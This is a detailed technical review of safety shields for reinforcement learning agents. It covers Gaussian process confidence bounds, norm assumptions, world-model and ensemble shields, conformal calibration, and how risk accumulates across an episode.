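A drone never returns to exactly the same position, speed and tilt, so a program that counted transitions would have at most one observation per state. To learn from nearby states, it needs an assumption about how similar their dynamics are. A Gaussian process makes this assumption through a kernel k(x, x′), the prior covariance between the unknown values at two state-action pairs x and x′.

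### A mean and an error bar at every point

A Gaussian process is a prior over functions in which the values at any finite list of points have a joint normal distribution. A common kernel is exp(−d²/(2l²)), where d is the distance between the points and l is a length scale. After some noisy measurements y, the posterior is another Gaussian process:

mean(x) = k_xᵀ · (K + λI)⁻¹ · y

sigma(x)² = k(x, x) − k_xᵀ · (K + λI)⁻¹ · k_x

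K contains the kernel values between pairs of measured points, k_x contains those between x and the measured points, and λ is the noise variance. When λ is 0.01, one measurement lowers sigma from 1 to 0.10 at the measured point. Sigma is still 0.80 one length scale away and almost 1 three length scales away.

With a fixed kernel, the measurements y affect the mean but not sigma, which depends only on where the agent has been. The error bar is therefore just as narrow when the measurements contradict the assumed smoothness. Programs usually fit the length scale to the data, which helps, but the prior then depends on the same data as the posterior.

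### Can the backup controller still save the system?

Goodall (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, uses these error bars to decide when a simple backup controller should take over. The designer supplies the controller and an invariant set, a region that the system never leaves while the controller is in charge. For each action that the agent proposes, the program does the following:

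1. It starts from the observed state and the known sensor noise.
2. It predicts the state after the proposed action, averaging the Gaussian process's predictions over all the states the system might be in.
3. It keeps only the mean and covariance of the result, treats it as a normal distribution, and repeats the prediction for up to N steps under the backup controller. Each step yields an ellipsoid that extends z standard deviations from the mean.
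4. It permits the action if every ellipsoid lies in the safe region and the last one lies in the invariant set. Otherwise the backup controller acts.

In one task, a cart must keep a pole within 0.2095 radians of upright. Suppose the predicted angle after five steps is 0.15 and z is 3.82. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the ellipsoid reaches 0.188 and passes. With a standard deviation of 0.02, it reaches 0.226 and the backup controller takes over.

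### Two readings of the same error bar

Under the Bayesian reading, the true dynamics are a random draw from the Gaussian process prior. The true value at any one point lies within 1.96 posterior standard deviations of the posterior mean with 95% probability. Covering many points at once with the same probability takes a larger multiplier, which the union bound puts at about 4.06 for 1,000 points.

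Under the frequentist reading, the dynamics are one fixed function f, and only the noise is random. The designer assumes that f belongs to the kernel's function space (its reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS) and that its norm there is at most B. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give a multiplier beta for which the true value lies within beta · sigma(x) of the mean at all points and all times, with probability at least 1 − delta:

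beta = B + (R/sqrt(λ)) · sqrt( ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 · ln(1/delta) )

(Their main display omits a square root on the determinant, which only widens the bound, but their next line agrees with this version.) The inputs come from different places:

| Input | Meaning | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| B | Upper bound on the norm of f | Assumed in advance |
| R | Bound on the spread of the noise | Knowledge of the sensors and disturbances |
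| λ | Noise variance used in the model | Chosen by the designer |
| K | Kernel values between measured points | Computed from the data |
| delta | Confidence error | Chosen by the designer |

The determinant grows with the data, and faster when the measurements are spread out. With λ at 0.01, R at 0.1 and delta at 1%, beta is B + 4.0 after ten measurements at one point, and B + 7.4 after ten at points too far apart to be informative about one another. Sigma usually shrinks faster than beta grows. After the ten measurements at one point, sigma at that point is 0.032. The pointwise 95% Bayesian band there is ±0.06, while the frequentist band, with B at 10, is ±0.44.

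The norm measures both the size and the roughness of a function. A single kernel-shaped bump of height 1 has a norm of 1. A function with a hundred such bumps, far apart, has a norm of 10, although it is no taller or steeper. B therefore limits how much the function can vary over its whole domain, including places the agent has never visited.

For the usual kernels, the two readings can't both be true. Neiswanger and Ramdas point out that a function drawn from a Gaussian process has an infinite norm with probability one. So if the Bayesian assumption is exactly right, no finite B bounds the norm. On a grid of N points, the norm of such a draw is typically about the square root of N, which grows without limit as the grid becomes finer.

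### Recovery-based shielding in practice

Goodall's guarantee limits the total violation probability over T steps to T · epsilon, provided each check has an error of at most epsilon. With epsilon at 0.0001, the limit is 2% for 200 steps and 10% for 1,000. This limit holds with confidence 1 − delta if the dynamics are suitably smooth, the error bars are valid when scaled by some multiplier beta, and the predicted distributions are close enough to normal.

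The appendix gives a formula for beta, but the experiments use a fixed z, 3.82 by default. This z is a quantile of the normal distribution, so it fits the Bayesian reading and includes no norm bound. Even under that reading, it covers only one limit at one time step. The cart has four limits (two for position and two for angle), and each check covers 20 steps by default, which makes 80 comparisons. To keep their total error probability below 0.0001, z would have to be about 4.7.

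The predictions also assume that the model's errors at different steps are independent. If the model's friction estimate is wrong, its errors will be similar at each step. In a system that neither damps nor amplifies errors, 20 independent errors add up to about 4.5 times the size of one, while 20 identical errors add up to 20 times. The mean model also wrongly assumes independence when it treats repeated slips as independent.

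Goodall tested the normality assumption with 5,000 simulated points per step. In the first obstacle task, the distribution failed the test at 13 of 21 steps. The measured skewness was small, but a limit nearly four standard deviations from the mean depends on the far tail, where 5,000 points provide almost no evidence.

Across ten tasks with five runs each, the shielded agent had no violations at the end of training. It had some early in training, while the error bars were still poorly calibrated. The backup controllers came from linearised versions of the true dynamics, so the dynamics were less unknown than the method suggests.

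In the hardest task, a hopping robot, the invariant set was so small that the shield intervened at every step, so the robot never used its learned policy. It still earned the full reward for staying upright. This result shows that the backup controller is safe but provides little evidence about the error bars.

### An interval MDP from a deep kernel

*Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (Reed and Lahijanian, 2024) uses Gaussian processes to build an interval MDP. The method divides the state space into small regions. For each region and action, it calculates where the mean prediction sends the region, widens the result by an error bound and the possible noise, and finds which regions the system might reach. This gives the interval for each transition probability.

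The shield then removes actions whose worst-case risk is above a limit. The recursion assumes that the agent will later take the riskiest action still available, so in states that pass, the total risk of any policy that obeys the shield stays within the limit.

Their error bound uses a norm bound B and bounded noise:

error(x) = sigma(x) · sqrt(B² − gamma) + a term for the noise that depends on delta

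Here gamma is a lower bound on the part of the squared norm that the data account for. The multiplier comes from theory rather than convention, but the paper gives no numerical value for B.

B is especially hard to justify here because the deep kernel passes the state through a neural network before applying an ordinary kernel. If the network maps two states to the same output, every function in the kernel's space has the same value at both. True dynamics that differ between those states are therefore outside the space, and no B is large enough. The bound also assumes a kernel fixed in advance, but in the smaller experiments the network was trained on all 1,000 data points per action, including the 100 used for the predictions.

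The method also includes delta in the intervals, which treats a wrong error bound as a random event that could happen anew at each step. For a fixed system and data set, however, a bound that is wrong for some region stays wrong at every visit. The final risk limit of 5% therefore mixes theta with delta. Separating them would require a stated probability that all the error bounds hold at once.

In simulations of a two-dimensional system, the shielded policies stayed safe for 1,000 steps from each of a million random starting points. In a spacecraft simulator, all 1,000 unshielded satellites failed within ten orbits, while all 1,000 shielded ones survived. The spacecraft guarantee covered only the next two one-minute steps, and for 20.4% of the model's states no action could meet it. When the team required permanent safety, the program found no safe action at all. The shield worked in this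 simulator, but the theorem does not guarantee safety over ten orbits.

### ActSafe and its sampled worst case

*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm that selects whole policies instead of blocking single actions. The algorithm keeps every dynamics model that has stayed within beta · sigma of the mean so far. A policy is acceptable if its expected cost per episode is within a budget under the worst of these models, or if it is close enough to a policy that passes this test by a margin. Among the acceptable policies, the agent first picks those that lead to the most uncertain states, which shrinks the error bars and makes more policies acceptable.

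The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − delta, every policy the agent uses is within the budget. It assumes smooth dynamics and costs, normal noise of known variance, a norm bound B and at least one policy known to be safe at the start. The budget limits the average cost, so it limits the probability of a violation only if the designer chooses suitable costs. For example, if each violation costs at least 1, a budget of 0.05 limits that probability to 5%.

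The Gaussian process experiments replace the theoretical set of models with several simulated trajectories. The program draws each next state from a normal distribution with the posterior mean and standard deviation, then takes the highest total cost among the trajectories. With ten trajectories, the largest of the ten draws at a given step is on average only about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Errors also partly cancel along each trajectory because the draws are independent. The experiments also replace the strict cost limit with a large penalty.

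Even so, ActSafe incurred no safety cost during ten episodes of learning on a pendulum and a cart with a pole, while a version that planned with the mean alone did. The comparison is good evidence for using a margin, but it doesn't test the margin in the theorem. For camera images, ActSafe replaces the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks and a tuned penalty.

### When beta is chosen by habit

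Fiedler and colleagues studied this gap between theorem and code in SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a system, such as a robot's controller, by trying only settings whose performance should stay above a threshold. To their knowledge, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt and its variants replaced the theoretical bound with a heuristic, typically setting beta to 2, 3 or 4.

They first generated 100 functions with a norm of 10 and drew 10,000 data sets from each. With beta at 2, the band failed to contain the whole function in an average of 2,727 data sets per function. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, which is close to the largest possible for that average. The band must therefore have failed rarely for many functions and nearly always for others, probably because the data covered only a quarter of the range. If the prior standard deviation is 1, the band is about ±2 far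 from the data, but a function with a norm of 10 can rise well above that.

The team then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one such function:

| Choice of beta | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Formula with the true norm, delta = 1% | 0 |
| Formula with the norm set to 2.5, delta = 1% | 1,338 |

The last row shows that the correct formula does not help if B is wrong. If λ matched the true noise, beta was at least 5.5 in that row's runs, which is higher than any of the usual values. Even so, 13% of the runs were unsafe, when the formula allowed 1%. One function can't show how often this happens elsewhere, but it is enough to refute the claim that a beta of 2 is safe in general.

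### Why the norm is so hard to know

The norm has many equivalent descriptions, including one that penalises high frequencies. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed them and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into a numerical upper bound. Measurements can give a lower bound on the norm but not an upper bound, because the function could have another bump between the measured points.

Choosing a very large B for safety makes the confidence band so wide that the algorithm may never leave its starting region. Users also cannot try several values, because the safety requirement applies from the first trial. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) therefore concludes that SafeOpt-type algorithms cannot currently be guaranteed safe in practice while they depend on the bound B.

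### Replacing the norm, estimating it or distrusting the prior

Fiedler and colleagues propose replacing the norm with a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the function can change with distance. If E is the largest possible measurement error and a trial at x gives the result y, then a new setting x′ is safe if:

y − E − L · distance(x, x′) ≥ threshold

With y at 1.0, E at 0.2, L at 2 and a threshold of 0, every setting within a distance of 0.4 of the measured one is certain to be safe if L and E are correct. The Gaussian process only guides the search, so a poor beta can waste trials but can't cause a violation. In the team's experiments, the method outperformed SafeOpt run with the theoretical beta on several classes of function.

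The method loses SafeOpt's guarantee about how much it will explore, and it assumes a largest error E, which normally distributed noise does not have. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that L and E are also unknown, and that estimating L is about as hard as estimating the norm. L is at least easier to discuss with an engineer, who may know how sharply a motor's response can change.

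A Lipschitz bound can be very conservative for a shield that predicts many steps ahead. If each one-step prediction may be off by up to e, and the system under its backup controller has a Lipschitz constant of 1.1, the worst-case error after 20 steps is about 57e.

Another approach learns the norm during the run. *PACSBO* (2024) needs no norm bound in advance, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* deliberately overestimates the norm from data and proves a safety theorem for its algorithm. Finite data can't rule out a bump where the function hasn't been sampled, so any such guarantee needs a further assumption about the function.

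Neiswanger and Ramdas use a Gaussian process prior without assuming it is correct, and build a confidence sequence of functions from the prior-posterior ratio. In a simulation, they drew a function from one Gaussian process and analysed it with another that had the wrong settings. The ordinary posterior band was overconfident after three observations and remained so after sixty. The confidence sequence started very wide and narrowed as data arrived. The drawback, as with failure probabilities, is that the confidence sequence is wider than the posterior band when the prior is correct.

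The method still needs a correct noise model and a restricted class of functions. The ratio depends on a function only through its values at the measured points, so on its own it can't rule out any values elsewhere. Neiswanger and Ramdas suggest restricting the class by a norm bound or a Lipschitz bound, which brings back the assumption the designer was trying to avoid. Even so, the designer no longer has to say which functions within the class are more probable.

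## How far can ensembles and learned world models be trusted?

For an agent that sees only camera images, designers usually replace the Gaussian process with a world model, a neural network that learns to simulate the environment. The network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how the list will change after an action. Its predictions include random draws, so simulating the same action twice can give two different futures. An approximate shield uses this simulator to check each action that the agent proposes:

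1. The world model simulates many futures that begin with the proposed action.
2. The program calculates the share of these futures that contain a safety violation.
3. If the share is at or below a threshold, the agent carries out the action.
4. Otherwise, a backup policy chooses the action instead.

The program only needs a safe or unsafe label for each visited state, so the designer doesn't have to supply a graph, an invariant set or a bound on smoothness.

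### From latent shielding to RECREG

He, León and Belardinelli (2021) introduced the method as latent shielding in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*. Their shield simulated 20 two-step futures in a grid world, and 10 six-step futures in a task where a car must stop near a cliff edge. In a grid with a fixed layout, the shield reduced training violations from 2,306 to 1,262, averaged over five agents. In a grid that changed between episodes, they fell only from 15,309 to 14,018. A comparison shield that looked ahead using the environment's own program had no violations in either grid, so the latent shield's remaining violations were avoidable.

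He and colleagues switched the learned shield off early in training, because an untrained model may label every state unsafe and stop the agent from exploring. They also accept that the agent has to enter unsafe states to learn to recognise them. The agent with the comparison shield had a less accurate world model, and they suggest that this may be because it never entered an unsafe state. A shield that works well can therefore keep the agent's world model from getting the data it needs about unsafe states.

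Approximate model-based shielding (AMBS), which Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) describe in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, increased the number of futures to 512. It also added a backup policy trained to avoid violations, and safety critics, which are networks that estimate the risk beyond the end of each simulated future. Goodall and Belardinelli tested it on five Atari games with DreamerV3, a widely used agent that learns inside a world model. These are the total violations over ten million steps of training:

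| Game | No shield | AMBS | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 | 33% |
| DoubleDunk | 877,499 | 66,248 | 92% |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 | 21% |
| KungFuMaster | 427,476 | 10,936 | 97% |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 | 45% |

Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller reductions could be partly chance. In Enduro, a driving game, two older agents without a world model or a shield had fewer violations than AMBS. The shield was supposed to allow an action only if the risk over the next 30 steps was at most 10%, but the Enduro agent averaged a violation every 76 steps. Either the violations came in clusters, or the risk was above the limit for much of training.

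Goodall and Belardinelli's *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) tests a later version in Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which a simulated vehicle drives to goals past hazards. The agent would steer through a hazard towards the goal, the backup policy would brake, and the agent would try again. Penalising the agent for predicted violations reduced this conflict. With the simplest penalty, the shielded agent had 9,354 violations in a million steps of the easiest task, compared with 24,996 for an agent trained with an adaptive penalty and no shield, but the shielded agent earned somewhat less reward. These results are averages over five runs and are more reliable than the Atari results.

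*RECREG* simulates the backup policy after the proposed action, whereas AMBS simulates the agent's own policy. AMBS therefore blocks an action when continuing with the agent's policy would be dangerous, even if the backup policy could still prevent the violation. RECREG blocks an action only if the risk would exceed a set limit even with the backup policy in control from the next step on. Goodall's Gaussian process shield also makes its predictions under the backup policy.

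In practice the two methods performed similarly. In the easiest Safety Gym task, the violation rate was 0.50% with RECREG, 0.38% with AMBS and 5.6% with no shield, and the difference between the two shields was well within the margin of error. Both shields reduced violations by more than 90%, but a rate of 0.5% still means about five unsafe steps in each 1,000-step episode.

### The number of simulated futures

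Simulation is cheap, so a designer can estimate the violation rate in the model as precisely as needed. By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimate is within epsilon of the model's true rate with probability at least 1 − delta if the number of futures m satisfies:

m ≥ ln(2/delta) / (2 · epsilon²)

A margin of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence requires m to be about 740 futures. With 512 futures the margin is 6 points, and with the 10 futures used in the cliff task it is 43 points. That early shield blocked an action if more than 15% of the futures contained a violation, so it allowed one bad future in ten. It would have allowed an action with a 30% risk in the model about 15% of the time.

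Small thresholds require far more futures under this formula. The deep-learning version of *RECREG* lists an error of 1 percentage point and a failure probability of 1%. With half of that error reserved for the model, its formula requires about 106,000 futures, but the experiments used 512. The proof also subtracts the error from the threshold. The threshold was 1% too, so this leaves zero, and a single bad future should be enough to block an action. The published algorithm omits the subtraction and allows an action with up to five bad futures in 512.

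A better statistical bound would solve most of this problem. If none of 512 futures contains a violation, the Clopper-Pearson method puts the model's violation rate below 0.9% with 99% confidence. If five do, the upper bound rises to about 2.5%. A shield that blocked whenever even one future contained a violation would have kept the risk in the model below 1% without extra simulation.

### The rate in the model is not the rate in the environment

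All of these figures describe the model. If a network has learned from 200 accident-free crossings that a ledge is safe, its simulated futures will be accident-free too, and simulating a billion of them would add no information about the ledge.

A forerunner of AMBS, described in Goodall and Belardinelli's *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023), derived its bound under the assumption of perfect transition dynamics and left the model's error for future work. The AMBS theorem does include this error. It measures error by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. For a margin of epsilon over n steps, the theorem assumes:

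total variation distance between the true and the predicted next state ≤ epsilon/n, in every state

With the Atari settings, epsilon is 9 percentage points and n is 30, so every one-step prediction must be within 0.3 points of the truth. The shield then permits an action if at most 1% of the simulated futures contain a violation, which is 9 points below the 10% limit to allow for error. Goodall and Belardinelli call the assumption "quite strong" and suggest that it may need to hold only in the states that matter for safety.

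The bound depends on n because errors add up over the steps. If the model's error is at most alpha per step, the true and simulated processes can be coupled so that they diverge with probability at most alpha at each step, and so at most n · alpha over n steps. The theorem's proof gives half this bound because it compares how often the two processes visit each state on average. But a violation depends on the whole path, so the halving isn't justified. For example, if the model misses a hazard of 0.3% per step, it misses a total risk of 8.6% over 30 steps, while the proof's bound is only 4.5%.

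*RECREG* repeats this step in its proof. Halving the permitted error per step closes the gap. The 2024 version of AMBS also closes it, because its condition, stated in terms of Kullback-Leibler divergence, is strict enough.

### Whether anything checks the assumption

In a small MDP, a designer can use visit counts to check a learned model's accuracy. *RECREG* gives a formula for the number of visits that makes every transition estimate accurate enough. This number is large because the permitted error shrinks as the horizon grows. In the earlier example of 400 states and four actions, with a horizon of 30 steps, a margin of 1 point and a delta of 10%, the standard L1 bound requires about 1.3 billion visits to each state-action pair. If the designer knows that each action has only three possible next states, about 53 million visits per pair are enough.

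The experiments with small MDPs therefore test the method without meeting the conditions of its theorem. Over the last 100 training episodes of ten runs, the version that learns a transition model reached its safety target in all four tasks with a target of 95% or 96%, but in only one of the five with a target of 99%. Most of the shortfalls were close to the margin of error, but in one task the safety level was 96.7%, with a margin of about half a percentage point.

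The deep version of RECREG assumes that its neural world model is accurate, but nothing checks this. It also uses a fixed risk limit of 1% per step, although the theorem requires the limits over all steps to add up to no more than the total permitted risk. Over an episode of 1,000 steps they add up to 1,000%, so they don't bound the total risk. *RECREG* acknowledges that treating the limit as a free setting gives up the guarantee. Keeping the total to 5% would require a limit of 0.005% per step and an even more accurate model.

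DreamerV3's training loss can't establish that its world model is as accurate as the 2024 theorem requires. The loss penalises the divergence between the latent state the network predicts without the next image and the one it computes with that image. Goodall and Belardinelli show that this divergence is an upper bound on the error in the underlying states, provided the latent state keeps everything relevant from the agent's history. With the Atari settings, the theorem requires the divergence to be below about 0.0000045 nats (a unit of information), but DreamerV3 stops reducing it once it falls below one nat. The actual error may still be far smaller than the loss.

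The theorem also requires accuracy in every state, but the loss is an average over the states the agent has visited. Goodall and Belardinelli say that their condition may hold only once the agent has explored the whole state space sufficiently. Even in one known state, ruling out a 0.3% chance of a hazard that the model missed, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,000 visits without the hazard occurring, and an agent that works from images may never see exactly the same state twice.

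The backup policy is another weak point. When AMBS overrides the agent, safety depends on the backup policy having finished learning, and that policy learns inside the same world model. If the model leaves out a hazard, the backup policy is not trained to avoid it.

### What ensembles measure

An ensemble is supposed to show where the model lacks data. The designer trains several networks from different random starting weights, often on different resamples of the data, and each network predicts a mean and a variance for the next state. The variance of the combined prediction has two parts:

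total variance = average of the members' variances + variance of the members' means

The first part estimates the randomness of the environment. The second is the members' disagreement, which designers use as a measure of ignorance.

A cautious shield can calculate the risk of an action under each ensemble member and use the highest. At best, the members would be independent draws from a correct posterior, and the true environment would be one more draw from the same distribution. With five members there are then six risks, each equally likely to be the highest, so the true risk exceeds the worst member's one time in six. Reducing this to one time in twenty takes 19 members. After 200 clean trials and with a uniform prior, the highest of five draws is typically about 1.0% and the highest of 19 about 1.6%, compared with a 95% credible bound of 1.48%.

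These numbers apply to one action followed by one fixed policy. By the union bound, a shield whose bounds must hold simultaneously for 1,600 state-action pairs, with a total delta of 5%, would need 31,999 ensemble members.

The trained networks in an ensemble are not draws from a posterior, and the difference is clearest for rare failures. If 200 trials contain no failures, neither does any bootstrap resample of them, so networks that learn the observed frequency will all predict zero risk, however many there are. A single failure in the data helps, but about 37% of resamples omit it. Different starting weights add some disagreement, but its size depends on the architecture and training and need not match the uncertainty in the posterior.

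The networks in an ensemble can also agree and be wrong in places the agent has never visited. If every network has learned on a dry floor that braking stops the robot within a metre, they may all predict the same on ice. Far from the data, a Gaussian process error bar returns to the width set by the prior, but nothing guarantees that an ensemble's predictions will spread out there.

Disagreement between ensemble members is better evidence of error than agreement is of accuracy. If two members' estimates of a risk differ by 20 percentage points, at least one of them is wrong by 10 points or more, but if they agree, they could still share an error of any size.

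*Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) uses an ensemble to plan ahead with a tube, a band around the planned path that should contain the true one. The method corrects the agent's action when necessary. Its first model is learned from a safe controller's data, so the agent doesn't have to cause accidents to get it. The method had significantly fewer violations than comparable learning methods. This supports using ensembles to make agents more cautious, but the tube contains the true path only if the ensemble's spread is wide enough.

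### Recalibrating a model's predictions

A designer can check a model's stated uncertainty against new data. A model is calibrated if, for example, its 90% intervals contain the outcome 90% of the time. *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple repair for models that fail this test. The method measures how often outcomes fall below each predicted quantile on transitions held out of training, then relabels the quantiles to match. If outcomes fall below the stated 99% quantile only 95% of the time, that quantile becomes the 95% quantile.

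The recalibrated models led to better planning. In a simulated running task, the agent matched the best earlier results with half as much data. The aim was higher reward, but a shield has a harder requirement, because calibration is an average over the states in the data. Suppose a robot spends 90% of its steps on a flat floor, where its 95% intervals contain the outcome 99% of the time, and 10% on a ledge, where they contain it only 59% of the time. The overall figure is 95%, so the model looks calibrated even though it is badly overconfident on the ledge.

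Calibrated one-step predictions don't guarantee calibrated forecasts of a whole path, because errors at successive steps can add up in the same direction. The same can happen with a Gaussian process.

### What a conformal threshold guarantees

Conformal prediction uses held-out data to set a threshold with a finite-sample guarantee. Suppose the designer has 199 transitions that the network didn't train on. The program scores each one, for example by the size of the prediction error, and takes the 190th smallest score as the threshold. The guarantee requires the next transition to be exchangeable with these 199, meaning that every ordering of the 200 is equally likely. The next transition's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200, so it is at or below the threshold with probability at least 95%.

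This is the same ranking argument as for the worst of 19 ensemble members, but applied to real observations instead of networks. It doesn't require a prior or an accurate network, since a poor network produces a large threshold. The guarantee is frequentist, like the coverage of a confidence set, but it concerns the next observation instead of the true model.

The 95% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over the next transition. With a particular set of 199 transitions, the true coverage typically differs from 95% by about 1.5 percentage points. The guarantee also applies to only one new transition, and the steps within a run aren't independent. To cover a whole run, the designer can give each run one score, such as its largest error, and calibrate on at least 19 complete runs.

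Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) apply the idea to a world model in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. They use the model's epistemic uncertainty to flag unseen hazards, and conformal prediction to set the threshold above which a prediction counts as unfamiliar. Their filter steers the robot away from both known failures and unfamiliar predictions, planning ahead so that it can act before the uncertainty becomes too high. In simulation and on a real robot arm controlled from camera images, the filter detected potential dangers early and proposed safe, familiar actions.

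The filter treats ignorance as a danger, which is a sensible response to unvisited states. But if the calibration data are familiar transitions, the conformal guarantee limits only how often the filter raises a false alarm on such transitions. It doesn't limit how often the filter misses a new hazard, because the calibration set contains no examples of one. For example, if the networks all make the same prediction on ice, their disagreement stays below any reasonable threshold.

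### When the shield changes the data

A learning agent also breaks exchangeability. Its policy changes as it learns, and the shield changes its behavior further by replacing the actions it blocks. The states the agent visits later therefore don't come from the same distribution as the calibration data.

Suppose that during calibration the agent spent 10% of its steps on the ledge, where half of the predictions had errors above the threshold, and that no predictions elsewhere did. The overall miss rate was then 5%, as intended. The agent later discovers that the ledge is a shortcut and spends 60% of its steps there. The miss rate rises to 30%, although neither the ledge nor the network has changed. Recalibrating on the new data gives a new threshold, which changes the shield and therefore the agent's behaviour again.

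Adaptive conformal methods give up the assumption of exchangeability. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), Gibbs and Candès adjust the error level used for the threshold after every observation:

new level = old level + gamma · (target error − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the last outcome was outside the predicted range and 0 otherwise, and gamma is a small step size. After a miss the level falls, which widens the next range. The average miss rate approaches the target for any sequence of data, even one an adversary chose. With a target of 5% and a gamma of 0.01, the miss rate is at most 14.6% over the first 1,000 steps and at most about 6% over the first 10,000.

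The guarantee applies only to the long-run average. An agent that spends 95% of its time on the flat floor and 5% on the ledge could have a miss at every step on the ledge and still meet the target. The method can also correct misses only after observing them, and on a ledge a miss may be a fall. Blocked actions provide no data for correction, since their outcomes never occur.

After training, the designer can freeze the agent, the world model and the threshold, and certify them on fresh runs. The same approach works for shields built from intervals without coverage. If 299 independent runs contain no violation, the probability of a violation in a run is below 1% with 95% confidence. This bound holds even if the networks are poor, provided that later runs happen under the same conditions.

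## What does a correct model still leave unguaranteed about actual violations?

If the learned set contains the true transition probabilities, any action that passes the worst-case test has a true risk of at most theta, provided the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. A trained agent usually doesn't, because it also takes the next risk the shield permits.

### Small risks that add up

Heck and colleagues give an example with three states in a row. In each of the first two, the agent can take a careful action, which leads safely to the next state, or a risky one with a 10% chance of disaster. The third state has an unavoidable 10% risk. The total permitted risk is 20%.

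A shield that tests each decision separately calculates the risk of the first risky action as 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%, because the recursion uses a careful action in the second state. The second risky action also has a calculated risk of 19%, because the recursion leaves out the risk already taken. Both actions pass, but an agent that takes both has a 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% probability of disaster. With twenty risky choices instead of two, that probability would be 89%, and each decision would still pass at 19%. Shields that compare each action with the safest alternative, such as Jansen and colleagues', have the same problem.

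A short lookahead can also hide risk that a better model would not reveal. In one of Brorholt and colleagues' tasks, the agent chooses one of two roads and follows it for 100 steps. The more rewarding road is dangerous. With theta at 5% and a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the final policy had a violation probability of 40.1%, the same as with no shield. With 100 steps or more, it was zero. In another task, where the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well, the violation probability fell from 47.1% with a 6-step lookahead to 4.0% with 100 steps and 1.5% with 200.

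### Why no shield is both safe and fully permissive

An ideal shield would cap the total risk at theta and never interfere with a policy that already respects the cap. Heck and colleagues prove that, for any theta strictly between 0 and 1, there are MDPs in which no shield does both. Their argument for a theta of 50% uses a robot that moves left or right at random with equal probability. On either side, it can stop, which is safe, or step off an edge, which is fatal.

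1. A policy that steps off only on the left has a total risk of 50%, so a fully permissive shield must allow stepping off on the left.
2. A policy that steps off only on the right also has a total risk of 50%, so the shield must allow stepping off on the right.
3. The shield then also allows a policy that steps off on both sides, which has a total risk of 100%.

The total risk depends on what the policy would have done on the other side, but the shield's only inputs are the path so far and the current choice. An optimistic shield assumes the safest behaviour on every path not taken. It never interferes with a safe policy, but it lets the robot step off on both sides. A pessimistic shield is safe because it assumes the most dangerous behaviour on those paths, but in the experiments it was about as restrictive as a shield that permits only the safest actions.

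A better solution is Heck and colleagues' online shield, which at first permits only the safest actions and records the choices it blocks. After each episode, it adds a blocked choice only if the riskiest policy it would then permit stays within the risk threshold theta. In a power-management task with known probabilities, a greedy agent reached a bad state 47.9% of the time. A shield that judged each choice separately left this figure unchanged at thresholds of 1%, 5% and 20%, while the online shield reduced it to 1.0%, 4.7% and 6.2%.

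The violation budget, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues introduced in 2025 for known probabilities, lets the agent make the commitment. Before the robot moves randomly, the agent must divide its 50% budget between the possible outcomes, for example into 100% on the left and 0% on the right. Every safe policy fits some division, so the shield doesn't have to exclude any. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the shield receives the division as an extra input.

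Shields on learned models differ in how they treat accumulated risk:

| Shield | Treatment of risk over several steps | Does it cap the risk of a whole episode? |
|---|---|---|
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues (2026) | Carries a violation budget | Yes |
| Reed and Lahijanian | Assumes the riskiest permitted action later | Yes, over its horizon, from states that pass |
| Goodall; *RECREG* | Gives each step its own allowance | Only if the allowances add up to no more than theta |
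| Brorholt and colleagues; *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*; Mitta and colleagues | Ignores past risk | No |

Brorholt and colleagues and the offline paper ignore past risk deliberately, to keep the computation tractable.

### From one episode to a whole run

Take a shield with a violation budget and a run of K episodes. At the start of each episode, the program builds the shield from the current set in a confidence sequence, keeps it fixed until the episode ends, and gives the agent a fresh budget of theta. If the set contains the truth, the probability of a violation in that episode is at most theta. If it doesn't, the probability could be as high as 1, but this happens with probability at most delta. Adding up the episodes gives:

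expected violations in K episodes ≤ K · (theta + delta)

With 10,000 episodes and both probabilities at 5%, the limit is 1,000 violations. Half of that limit allows for chance violations when the set is correct, and the other half allows for the 5% chance that a set is wrong, in which case the formula assumes a violation in every episode.

An operator with a single run needs a limit that holds with high probability. While the sets contain the truth, the number of violations so far minus theta for each episode is a supermartingale, a process whose expected next value is no higher than its present value. The Azuma-Hoeffding inequality, which extends Hoeffding's inequality to such processes, gives this limit with probability at least 1 − delta′:

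violations ≤ K · theta + sqrt( K · ln(1/delta′) / 2 )

With delta′ at 5%, this is 500 + 122 = 622. The confidence sequence and the inequality can each fail with probability 5%, so there are at most about 622 violations with probability at least 90%. Comparing the count with a binomial distribution lowers the limit to 536 at the same confidence. Both limits require all the sets to be correct together, which a confidence sequence provides. Zheng and Ratliff's algorithm has the same structure, but for average costs instead of violations.

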